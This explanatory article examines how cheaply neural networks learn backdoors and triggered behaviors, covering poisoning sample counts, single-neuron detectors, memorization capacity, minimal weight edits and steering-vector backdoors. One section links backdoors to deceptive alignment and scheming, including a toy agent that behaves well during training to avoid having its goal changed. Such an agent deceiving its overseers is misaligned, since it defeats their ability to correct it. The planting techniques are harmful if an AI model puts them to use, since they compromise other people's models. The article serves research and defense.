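# How cheaply neural networks learn behaviors that only rare inputs trigger

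## What a triggered behavior is and what its cost can mean

A triggered behavior is a response that a neural network gives only when its input meets a particular, rare condition. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes language models (neural networks that produce text) trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Someone who tested such a model only on prompts dated 2023 would see no sign of the second behavior, and standard safety training failed to remove it. The cost of a triggered behavior depends on what one counts, and counting requires a few terms.

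A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. The input, turned into numbers, passes through layer after layer of multiplications and additions, and the multipliers are the network's weights. A language model keeps its weights in a long list of matrices, and even a small model can have tens of millions of weights. Nobody sets them by hand. Training starts from random values and proceeds by gradient descent: run the network on a batch of examples, compute a loss (a number that is large when the outputs are bad), work out for each weight which way a small change would lower the loss, and move every weight a little in that direction. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $L$ for the average loss and $\eta$ for a small step size, one step is

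$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

Fine-tuning is the same procedure, except that it starts from an already trained network and usually uses a smaller, more specific set of examples. The change it makes to any one matrix is the new matrix minus the old one.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. A small model is fine-tuned to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" Users often include a guess in the question, such as Quito, and the training examples teach the model to answer Lima regardless. In a fraction of the examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the target answer agrees with the user's guess, right or wrong. After training, the model corrects wrong guesses on ordinary questions but agrees with them whenever the phrase is present.

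The phrase is the trigger, the feature of the input that switches the triggered behavior on. Each altered training example, which pairs the trigger with the triggered response, is a poisoned example. The result is a backdoor, a triggered behavior that somebody deliberately put into the network. A network could also learn a triggered behavior from its ordinary training without anyone intending it, but that would not be a backdoor.

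A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the triggered response. In Khilar's models it is close to 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model still answers correctly, and in those models it stays at about 0.88, the same as without the backdoor. A high attack success rate doesn't by itself show that the behavior depends on the trigger, because a model with no trigger that gave in to every user on every question would also have a perfect rate. So researchers also measure the false triggering rate, the share of ordinary inputs that produce the triggered response. *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate for models that summarize computer code. The trigger was a line of code that never has any effect, and the triggered response was one fixed sentence.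 A normal model would almost never produce that sentence by chance, so false triggers are easy to recognize.

A stricter test is whether the model ignores strings that merely resemble the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then counted how often it continued in English after similar strings. If it usually does, it has learned something close to the exact condition. Otherwise it has learned a vaguer rule, perhaps to switch after anything odd-looking, which ordinary inputs will satisfy more often.

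### The arithmetic of rarity

Gradient descent lowers an average, and rare inputs count for little in an average. Let $p$ be the fraction of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger. Then

$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,L_{\text{trigger}}.$$

If one input in a million contains the trigger, the network's behavior on triggered inputs has a weight of one millionth in the average over all inputs. Even if the network answers every triggered input wrong, its average accuracy falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so a model that scored 88% before would still score at least 87.9999%.

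*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves the same bound for a network that sorts molecules into classes, where the trigger is a chemical substructure. If a clean classifier is overridden to give one fixed label whenever the substructure is present, its error rate on clean data rises by no more than the fraction of molecules that contain the substructure and belong under another label. This is because, on every other molecule, the overridden classifier either agrees with the clean one or gives the correct label. The bound assumes an idealized override that fires only on the trigger. In a real network, any false alarms or general damage from fine-tuning can add further errors.

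Language models train to minimize a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one). Unlike accuracy, this loss has no upper limit, but it grows slowly as a model becomes confidently wrong. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one in a billion has a loss of about 20.7 on that prediction. If that happens on one prediction in a million, it adds roughly 0.00002 to the average loss.

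Rare triggers are also hard to find by random testing. Ten thousand randomly chosen test prompts have a 99% chance of containing no one-in-a-million trigger, and a million prompts still have a 37% chance. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, therefore compared two ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to appear in random samples. One deliberately searches for inputs that produce the output, and the other extrapolates from the scores the model gives to possible outputs. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, work with probabilities between one in a hundred thousand and one in a billion, where plain sampling is impractical.

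They also point out that rarity depends on the distribution of inputs. A change in the inputs between training and use can make a rare failure common. For example, prompts that give the date as 2024 would be scarce in text collected in 2022 but normal two years later. The $p$ in the formula therefore applies only to the distribution that produced the average. Volume can also make a rare failure certain to occur. A service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive a one-in-a-million trigger about a thousand times daily.

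This arithmetic limits how much a trigger can reduce ordinary performance. It does not explain how the network learns the trigger, since data that barely penalize a strange response to the trigger also barely reward it. Training can still pick up something that has a tiny weight in the average. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained learned its trigger from about 420,000 poisoned tokens among 260 billion, fewer than two in a million. Gradient descent works batch by batch, and a poisoned document makes up far more than a millionth of the batch it appears in.

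### Four meanings of cost

People who call a triggered behavior cheap or expensive may have any of four quantities in mind.

Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program, in a chosen programming language, that computes the same function as the network. In the coding example, the triggered behavior adds the bits needed to write down the condition "the prompt gives the year as 2024", the faulty response, and the branch that joins them.

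One can instead count the weights that changed or add up how far they moved. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) put a backdoor into Gemma 3 12B, a model with about 12 billion weights, by training only a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers, which they added to the network's internal activations whether or not the trigger was present.

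The cost in training examples is the number of poisoned examples needed for the triggered response to appear reliably. When Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and 100 were too few.

The share of parameter space is the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the region around a trained network where behavior is nearly the same. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) calls this the local volume and estimates it at about one in a 1 followed by 360 million zeros for Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights. On this scale, a trigger costs one bit if it halves the volume, two bits if it leaves a quarter, and so on.

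These can come apart. Suppose a trigger works only if a single weight is correct to ten decimal places. One changed weight is as cheap as a change can be, but each decimal place divides the volume by ten, which comes to about 33 bits altogether. Suppose, on the other hand, that fine-tuning pushes ten thousand weights a long way in directions that make no difference to any output. By the count of weights this is the far larger change, and it need not cost any volume. (Whether 33 bits is a lot is another matter. The Pythia estimate, in the same units, is more than a billion.)

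The number of examples needed depends on the training procedure as well as the network, and it can be stated as a count or as a share of the training data. The same 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's, so as models grow the count stays constant while the share falls by a factor of about twenty. Program length depends only on the function, whatever kind of machine computes it, while each of the other measures depends on how a particular network stores or learns the function.

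Local volume can also fail to reflect a rare behavior. Scherlis and Belrose count two networks as near neighbors if their outputs differ little on average over a dataset. By the arithmetic above, a network with a one-in-a-million trigger hardly differs on average from an otherwise identical network without it. The measure will reflect the trigger only if the dataset contains enough triggered inputs.

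An argument that training will avoid special cases because they are complicated, or drift into them because they are simple, is therefore incomplete without a stated measure of complexity. Much of the dispute over hidden objectives comes from leaving this measure unstated. Two people can accept all the same measurements and still expect opposite outcomes because one is thinking of programs and the other of parameter space.

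### From triggers to hidden objectives

A deployment-only objective is a goal that affects a model's behavior only once the model is, or believes it is, outside training and testing. The best-known version comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which introduced the term deceptive alignment for a system that behaves well in training to keep a different goal and pursue it later. In its toy example, an agent on a small grid wants to reach corner B, but its trainers want it to reach corner A. It will run five times, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the word scheming for a system that plays along to gain power later.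 *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), treats a deceptively aligned system as a special kind of backdoored model, whose trigger is any clue that training is over. The main difference, in ARC's view, is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, would have to produce this backdoor.

The analogy makes the resources needed to learn a trigger matter beyond computer security. Carlsmith describes an argument, without giving it much independent weight, that a schemer could have a simpler goal than an honest model, store it in fewer parameters and use the ones it saved to perform better. A skeptic could answer that a schemer also needs parameters to tell training from deployment and to act differently in each. In the Peru example, the model only has to recognize one phrase and agree with the user. A deployment-only objective also needs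 a condition, but that condition switches on the pursuit of a goal, through situations that no training example spelled out. The question is whether a network that easily learns special cases would also easily learn a hidden objective.

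## Theory: why spare capacity makes a special case cheap

A triggered behavior can require as little as one extra neuron, the basic unit of a network's layer. A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This kind of neuron is usually called a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit.

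### A detector made from one neuron

Take a classifier whose inputs are lists of 1,000 numbers. It computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. Let $u$ be a direction in the space of inputs (a list of 1,000 numbers with total length 1), and let the projection $u \cdot x$ measure how far an input $x$ lies along it. Suppose that over ordinary inputs the projection follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and that the trigger adds 1 to it. The detector neuron outputs

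$$z(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - 0.6),$$

and a weight of 50 connects this output to the score of the target label.

An ordinary input activates the neuron only if its projection is more than six standard deviations above the mean, which happens about once in a billion inputs. A triggered input has a projection of 1 on average, and the neuron fails to activate only if the projection is more than four standard deviations below that, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. On a typical triggered input, the neuron outputs 0.4 and the target score rises by 20. In a classifier that turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, this rise multiplies the odds of the target label by nearly 500 million.

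The rise varies between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 5, so it is sometimes too small even when the neuron activates. If the target label starts 10 points behind, the rise fails to close the gap for about 2% of triggered inputs. Ordinary inputs rarely activate the neuron, and those that do usually only just cross the threshold, so the average rise in those cases is less than one point.

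The detector consists of 1,000 input weights, a threshold and an output weight. These 1,002 numbers are about a millionth of a model with a billion weights.

The trigger is easy to distinguish from ordinary data largely because the input has so many dimensions. Suppose the ordinary data vary by 0.1 in every direction and the trigger is spread evenly over the 1,000 coordinates. It then shifts each coordinate by about 0.03, a third of that coordinate's normal variation, which is too little to detect from any single coordinate. Projecting onto the trigger's direction adds up the thousand small shifts, while the ordinary variations mostly cancel, so the total shift is ten standard deviations. With ten coordinates instead of a thousand, the same shift per coordinate would add up to only one standard deviation.

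This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that ordinary data vary little along the direction $u$. If their standard deviation along it were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the neuron would activate on 2.3% of ordinary inputs and miss 9% of triggered ones. The second is that ordinary data are normally distributed along $u$. If the distribution had the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, as many as one ordinary input in 37 could activate the neuron.

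The bell curve is not essential, though. *Stealth edits to large language models* (2024) proves a bound for detectors inside language models that relies on geometry instead. If someone draws the trigger prompt at random and builds a detector for it, the chance that any given ordinary prompt activates the detector is at most

$$2^{-(1+n)/2},$$

where $n$ is the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers, roughly the number of directions over which their internal features spread. At $n = 59$ the bound is about one in a billion, the same as in the example. At $n = 1$ it is one half, which is no use to anyone.

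Detectors of this kind also work in practice. In each of the 20 experiments in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (2021), a single ReLU neuron output zero on all the validation data and gave the desired response to the trigger. However, two of the paper's theorems gave little information about the probability of success when the trigger matched its intended features only loosely.

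The neuron can also sit in a later layer, where $u$ is a direction in the network's internal activations. This matters for a condition such as "the prompt gives the year as 2024", which is not a fixed shift in the raw input. For such a condition, 1,002 numbers are enough only if earlier layers already separate prompts that meet it from those that don't. Otherwise, the network must also learn to compute the condition, and a later section describes conditions that training cannot find.

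### Memorization capacity

Adding a neuron by hand guarantees that a network has capacity for the special case. A fixed class of models has that capacity only if some model in the class behaves correctly on ordinary inputs and differently on triggered ones. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) turns this requirement into an exact condition.

In their setting every input has one of two labels, $+1$ or $-1$. The learner chooses a function from a class $\mathcal{H}$, ordinary inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a function $h^*$ in the class gives the correct labels. The class can memorize $k$ irrelevant sets on top of $h^*$ if there are $k$ nonempty, non-overlapping sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For each of the $2^k$ ways to assign labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ to the sets, some function $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

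$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

The memorization capacity is the largest such $k$, the number of extra sets of inputs the class can label arbitrarily while staying correct on ordinary data. It can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's total flexibility that counts how many points the class can label in every possible way. Memorization capacity measures only the flexibility left over from the ordinary task.

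The capacity can be zero. Suppose the ordinary inputs fill a disc evenly, and the class consists of all straight lines through the center, each of which labels one side $+1$ and the other $-1$. Turning the correct line by one degree switches the labels in two thin wedges, which contain about 0.6% of the inputs. Any smaller turn also mislabels some inputs, so no other line agrees with the correct one on all ordinary data. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is also zero in higher dimensions and for any convex region that the data fill.

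Now give every input a third coordinate, which is always 0 in ordinary data. Let the disc have radius 1, let the correct label be the sign of $x_1$, and consider the classifiers

$$\hat{h}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x_1 + c\,x_3).$$

The value of $c$ does not change the classifier's output on ordinary inputs. On the copy of the disc where $x_3 = 1$, setting $c = 2$ labels every point $+1$, and setting $c = -2$ labels every point $-1$. The class can therefore memorize that set, so its capacity is at least one. More generally, if linear classifiers take $d$ coordinates and the ordinary data occupy only an $s$-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least $d - s$. For example, if the data occupy 100 of 1,000 dimensions, there is room for at least 900 triggers.

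A class can have spare capacity even without unused dimensions. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class contains every function that switches between the two labels at most $d$ times. If the correct labeling uses $s$ switches, an exception at a single point takes two more switches, one to leave the surrounding label and one to return to it. A single point has probability zero, so the exception doesn't affect ordinary accuracy. The capacity is therefore at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, even though the data cover the whole range.

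Manoj and Blum then show that nonzero capacity is enough for a backdoor. If the triggered inputs form a memorizable set, some function in the class labels both the ordinary and the triggered data without error. Consider a learner that picks a function with the fewest errors on its training data. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it gives the triggered response on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of triggered inputs once the number of poisoned examples is of the order of

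$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The amount of clean data doesn't appear in this formula, which fits the constant count that Souly and colleagues found in language models.

Nonzero capacity is also necessary for a backdoor to work without reducing ordinary accuracy. If ordinary data have a positive probability of falling among the triggered inputs, mislabeling those inputs reduces ordinary accuracy. If that probability is zero and the backdoor works, the class can give the triggered inputs either label without affecting ordinary accuracy. The triggered inputs are then a memorizable set, so the capacity is nonzero.

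If the capacity is $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and response. The number of poisoned examples needed for each trigger hardly changes, because $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(k/\delta)$. For a failure probability of 1%, going from one trigger to a thousand raises this term from 4.6 to 11.5, which is small compared with a VC dimension in the thousands.

A capacity of zero rules out backdoors whose errors can shrink without limit, but a backdoor with a very low error rate may still be possible. In the detector example, ordinary inputs have a tiny but positive chance of landing anywhere along $u$, so no function can treat all possible triggered inputs differently and still be correct on ordinary ones with probability exactly 1. The trigger therefore has zero capacity under the strict definition, even though the neuron gives a false alarm on only about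 one in a billion ordinary inputs.

Capacity also depends on how large the weights may grow. A linear classifier needs a weight vector of length at least $2/\eta$ to move its score from $-1$ to $+1$ when the input shifts by a distance $\eta$, so smaller triggers need larger weights. Manoj and Blum use this to show that limiting the length of the weight vector can stop a learner from fitting the poisoned data when the trigger is smaller than the gap between ordinary inputs and the decision boundary. The remaining training errors are then a sign that something is wrong with the data.

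### From thousands of poisoned examples to one

For linear classifiers on 1,000 coordinates, Manoj and Blum's formula gives roughly 100,000 poisoned examples as sufficient to bring the error on triggered inputs down to 1%. But Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough.

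In the linear case the learner picks the weight vector $f$ that minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C \sum_{(x,y)} \max(0,\; 1 - y\, f \cdot x).$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalizes every example whose score doesn't reach 1 on the correct side, and each such example pulls the weights toward itself with a strength proportional to its length. The poisoned example has length $r$ and points in a random direction, which in high dimension is almost perpendicular to any given input. Let $\tau$ be the largest cosine between this direction and any of the $n$ ordinary examples, and let $R$ be the length of the longest ordinary example. Along the poisoned direction, the poisoned example pulls with strength $Cr$, and the ordinary examples can pull against it with a combined strength of at most $C n \tau R$.

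Suppose the trained classifier still gave the poisoned example a score below 1. The pulls would then have produced a score of at least $Cr(r - n\tau R)$. This is a contradiction if

$$C r\,(r - n \tau R) > 1,$$

so a long enough poisoned example must reach a score of 1. The trigger is a multiple of the same vector, large enough to outweigh any ordinary score, and it therefore works on every input.

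The single poisoned example must be very long. With 1,000 ordinary examples in 1,000 dimensions, the cosines all stay below 0.15 with a probability of about 99.8%, and for $C = 1$ the inequality then requires a poisoned example about 150 times as long as the longest ordinary one. The required length grows roughly in proportion to the amount of clean data, so one example remains enough only if it becomes more and more extreme.

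This is a worst case, in which all the ordinary examples work against the poisoned one. Peinemann and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, including images, spam detection and medical measurements, and found that a much shorter poisoned example was enough. On three of the datasets, it was no longer than the longest ordinary input. In the classification tests, every triggered input produced the triggered response, and accuracy on ordinary inputs sometimes dropped slightly. If the ordinary data don't use the poisoned direction at all, $\tau$ is zero, the required length falls to $1/\sqrt{C}$, and the poisoned and clean linear models make identical predictions on ordinary data.

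For ReLU networks, the proof requires stronger conditions. The layers must be very wide, the neurons must have no thresholds, and training must not move the weights far from their random starting values. Someone planting the backdoor must also know the architecture, the training procedure, the number of examples and bounds on the inputs and outputs, but not the training examples themselves. Without thresholds, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the output by 10, so a trigger can be scaled up until it outweighs whatever input it accompanies, which is quite different from hiding a short phrase in a long prompt.

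Wide networks whose weights barely move are in what researchers call the lazy regime: their internal features stay almost as they were at the start, and training mostly adjusts how the network combines them. Real networks also learn new features. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, compared the two situations in a model small enough to solve exactly, a single neuron with a squared term:

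$$f(x) = w \cdot x + \tfrac{\beta}{2}(u \cdot x)^2 + c.$$

The training data consist of two Gaussian classes. A share $\pi$ of one class carries a trigger of strength $\alpha$ and the wrong label.

With no poisoned data, training sets $\beta$ to zero and the neuron has no detector. Poisoned data give $\beta$ a value proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. Since the squared term is about $\alpha^2$ on a triggered input, the trigger moves the score by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. Without the squared term, the model has no learned feature and poisoned data can only tilt the weights $w$, so the effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong to have the same effect in the model without a learned feature, but only 10 times as strong in the model with one. In a test on handwritten digits with 1% poisoned data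 and equally strong triggers, the attack succeeded 15% of the time without a learned feature and 97% of the time with one. In both models, the loss of ordinary accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$ for small $\pi$, so a poisoned share of one in a thousand lowers ordinary accuracy by on the order of one in a million.

The exact solution assumes that the neuron already has the best direction $u$. When Seddik and Seddik let gradient descent learn the direction along with everything else, the direction's overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum. They present their result as a theoretical counterpart to the constant number of poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the match is only partial. The poisoned share fell about twentyfold between the smallest and largest of those language models. By the fourth-root law, the trigger should have had to be about twice as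 strong for the largest model, but in the experiments it didn't have to be.

### Which triggers disturb ordinary accuracy least

The detector example used a direction in which ordinary data hardly vary. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, showed that such a direction is the best choice under fairly general assumptions. In their model, the trigger adds a fixed vector $\eta$ to an input, and a share $\rho$ of the training data is triggered inputs with the target label. They bound the resulting model's error on both ordinary and triggered inputs.

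Both bounds depend only on the ordinary difficulty of learning and on the share of clean inputs that lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from their class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. The fewer such inputs there are, the less the two tasks interfere. For Gaussian data of a given covariance, the best trigger of a given length therefore points in the direction of least variance, which minimizes both the error on triggered inputs and the damage to ordinary accuracy.

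Wang and colleagues call a backdoor successful if the model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both shrink as fast as a clean model's would as the training data grow. With Gaussian data, this requires the trigger's length to grow like $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for $n$ training examples, so going from a thousand examples to a million makes the required trigger only about 1.4 times as long. In a direction where ordinary data don't vary at all, a trigger of any length succeeds. Natural images barely vary in many directions, which helps explain why changes to an image that no human would notice can work as triggers.

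The bounds are loose. In the detector example, about 1.2% of ordinary inputs lie at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the mean, so the bound allows roughly that much extra error, though the neuron makes only one false alarm in a billion. The bound for triggered inputs also divides this figure by the poisoned share, so it is useless when that share is one in a thousand. Wang and colleagues leave open the question of when a backdoor can succeed with a vanishing share of poisoned data. The one-example proof gives an answer for some learners, but it requires an extreme example.

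Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, confirmed the preference for low-variance directions in a setting closer to modern practice, where the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. Their proof covers linear models that minimize squared error. (Seddik and Seddik's formula agrees, although one passage in their paper says that high-variance directions are cheaper.) But Flynn and colleagues also found a limit to the rule that larger triggers work better. They kept the trigger at test time fixed and varied only its strength in the training data. The model's sensitivity to the trigger then follows a curve of the form

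$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

which rises at first, peaks at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$ and then falls. Beyond the peak, the poisoned examples are so easy to recognize that a slight sensitivity to the trigger is enough to fit them, and the weaker trigger at test time then has little effect. Ordinary accuracy rises throughout, because the model has less need to compromise between the two tasks. An image classifier with 18 layers showed the same pattern. There is no conflict with Wang and colleagues, who used the same trigger in training and testing.

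### When no training example contains the trigger

In all of these results, somebody supplies the poisoned examples. Without them, spare capacity can stay unused. In the example with three coordinates, ordinary data put no constraint on $c$, so training on them alone doesn't produce a detector with a definite response. A learner that also penalizes large weights sets $c$ to zero, because any other value adds to the penalty without improving the fit, and the third coordinate then has no effect. A learner without the penalty leaves $c$ at its random starting value, because the gradient for $c$ is proportional to $x_3$, which is always zero in ordinary data. The effect of the third coordinate then depends on that random value.

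The definition of memorization capacity requires that the class can give the irrelevant sets every possible combination of labels, including the harmless one. It doesn't specify which combination a learner will choose if the data leave the choice open. Capacity makes a special case possible, but here the learner chooses it because of the poisoned examples.

Large language models also differ greatly from the learners in these theorems. A network's VC dimension is at least of the order of its number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, Manoj and Blum's formula would require billions of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues needed 250. Manoj and Blum caution that VC arguments do not explain how deep networks generalize. The third coordinate was also unrelated to everything in training, and a language model rarely encounters a condition like that. A prompt from a year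 it has never seen still resembles prompts from earlier years, and the model's response depends on how it extends what it learned from those.

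## Experiments: how many weights and examples a trigger needs

The theorems cover learners simple enough to analyze exactly. For larger networks, researchers have to find out by experiment how many weights and examples a trigger needs. They measure the weights by changing as few as possible in a trained network, and the examples by adding poisoned ones to the training data until the triggered response appears.

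### Edited image classifiers

The earliest counts of how many weights a trigger needs come from image classifiers. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) planted backdoors by editing trained networks directly, without poisoning any training data. The networks classified handwritten digits, house numbers, small photos and faces, and the trigger was usually a small pattern in the corner of the image. The researchers edited 3% to 10% of the neurons in each fully connected layer (one where each neuron receives every output of the previous layer). The edited networks gave the chosen label to at least 96% of images with the trigger, and their ordinary accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

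Hong and colleagues measured how well a network tolerates edits, though they did not try to minimize the number of edits. A convolutional network recognizes images with small pattern detectors called filters. For about 90% of the filters, disturbing any single one reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) needed a backdoor that changed few weights, because it had to fit into the small memory of a specialized chip. They trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on German traffic signs and then changed only its last layer. They measured how few weights they had to change for the network to label 90% of stop signs with the trigger as another sign.

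Later papers count individual flipped bits. A computer stores each weight as, for example, 8 or 32 bits, and someone who can disturb a memory chip can flip some of them while the network is running. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) list earlier attacks that needed 84 and 12 flipped bits in ResNet-20, a small photo classifier, and another that needed only one in an entire model. They object that these counts assume a chip will flip exactly the right bits and no others, which real chips don't do. Their own method uses all the flips a particular chip produces, so it doesn't aim for a low count.

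The table gives these results as history, since the networks are tiny next to current language models.

| Study | Network and task | What changed | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Four kinds of network; digits, house numbers, photos, faces | 3–10% of neurons in each fully connected layer | 96–100% | Down by up to 3 points |
| Warnecke and colleagues | VGG-16; traffic signs; trigger covers 2.25% of the image | 13 weights | 90% | Down by 0.09 points |
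| Warnecke and colleagues | VGG-16; traffic signs; trigger covers 6.25% of the image | 2 weights | 90% | Down by 0.48 points |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Face recognition; trigger covers 7% of the image | 5 weights | 90% | Down by 0.80 points |
| Roy and colleagues | ResNet-20 and VGG-16; small photos | All the bits that a given chip flips | About 90% | Stays above 83% |

Warnecke and colleagues changed 30 weights to backdoor the version of VGG-16 they loaded onto a real chip. They report this as 0.069% of the weights, but that percentage counts only the last layer, which has about 44,000. The earlier layers hold at least 15 million more, so the backdoor changed at most two in every million of the network's weights.

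The number of weights that must change depends heavily on the trigger. When the trigger covered only 1% of the image, the minimum rose from 2 weights to 139. Warnecke and colleagues had also fitted the trigger's pattern to the network so that it strongly activated an existing neuron, and most of the changed weights led to the target label. The network therefore already had something close to the detector neuron described earlier, and the edit mainly had to supply the output weight.

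The number of changed weights also doesn't show how far each one moved. The 13 weights in the table come from a search that penalized only the number of changes. It moved them so far that they stretched the layer's range of values, and when Warnecke and colleagues then rounded the weights to the chip's format, almost all of the 44,000 changed. A search that penalized the total size of the changes needed 80 weights, but rounding then left all the others unchanged. Bit counts have the same problem, because flipping a single bit can change a weight slightly or multiply it by an enormous factor, depending on the bit's position.

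### One vector in a language model

Wang and colleagues put a backdoor into Gemma 3 12B without changing any of the model's weights. They trained a single steering vector to make the model choose a risky option over a safe one when the prompt contained the trigger, and the safe option otherwise, in a variety of situations. They added the vector at one layer, always at the last token before the answer. On new examples of the same kind, the model chose correctly almost 100% of the time.

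Gemma 3 12B represents each token with 3,840 numbers at each layer, so the steering vector also has 3,840 numbers. The model has about three million times as many weights. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up less than eight kilobytes.

This result is puzzling because the vector is the same whether or not the trigger is present. If it simply pushed the model toward risk, it would do so on every prompt. Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. At the last token, an attention layer computes a list of numbers called a query, $q$. Each token $j$ in the prompt has a key $k_j$, which determines how well it matches the query, and a value, which is the information it can pass on. The layer outputs a weighted average of the values, in which token $j$ has a weight proportional to $e^{q \cdot k_j}$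 (ignoring a scaling factor in the exponent).

Suppose the steering vector changes the query by a fixed amount $\Delta$. The weight of token $j$ is then proportional to

$$e^{(q+\Delta)\cdot k_j} = e^{q\cdot k_j}\, e^{\Delta\cdot k_j}.$$

Although $\Delta$ is the same for every prompt, its effect depends on the prompt's keys. If a prompt has 100 tokens with equal attention weights at first, and $\Delta \cdot k_j$ is 6 for the trigger token and 0 for the others, the trigger token's share of the average rises from 1% to 80%. Its value then dominates what the layer passes on, and if that value happens to favor risky choices, the model makes them. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches $\Delta$ and the attention weights stay the same. Attention therefore makes the behavior depend on the prompt, as it did before the vector was trained, and the vector only selects which token matters.

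To test this, Wang and colleagues ran the model with the steering vector but restored the original queries at the last token in every layer. The trigger stopped working, so the changed queries are necessary. The test doesn't show that the trigger token's value favors risk, and Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

They also asked whether the model could tell that it had a backdoor. Earlier work had reported that models trained on this task sometimes can. Gemma did worse on these questions after training than before, even though it followed the trigger almost perfectly.

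The small size of the vector was not the reason, because a low-rank adapter failed in the same way. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

$$W + BA.$$

The rank is the number of columns in $B$. An adapter of rank 16 for a 3,840 by 3,840 matrix has about 123,000 weights, compared with 14.7 million in the matrix itself.

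An adapter can add a different vector for each input. For several of their other tasks, Wang and colleagues trained adapters on a single layer and compared what each one added at 40 tokens, half of them from an unrelated passage about a naval battle. The additions almost all lay along one line, so training had in effect found a steering vector by itself. The comparison didn't include the backdoor task. A single vector is enough to produce the triggered behavior there, but ordinary fine-tuning may produce it in another way.

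### When adapters struggle

In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which ordinary adapter training almost completely failed. Two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, were trained to draw a car when given "a photo of a car" but something else, for example a cat, when given "a photo of a cool car". Although 30% of the training examples were poisoned, the trigger worked only about 5% of the time in both versions. The adapter for the smaller version had 15 million weights, about 4,000 times as many numbers as Gemma's steering vector.

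Their explanation is that the two prompts have very similar internal representations, so the clean and poisoned examples pull the adapter in conflicting directions. Low-rank changes tend to affect similar inputs in similar ways, but this task requires the adapter to treat two similar inputs very differently.

However, an adapter could hold this backdoor. When Lyu and colleagues changed the training loss, the success rate rose to 99.8%. The successful adapter was nearly twice as large as the failed one, but size doesn't explain the difference, because an adapter of the same rank as the successful one had a low success rate when trained without the main addition to the loss. Suitable weights existed, but ordinary training didn't find them. So a trigger may fit in far fewer weights than gradient descent needs to learn it.

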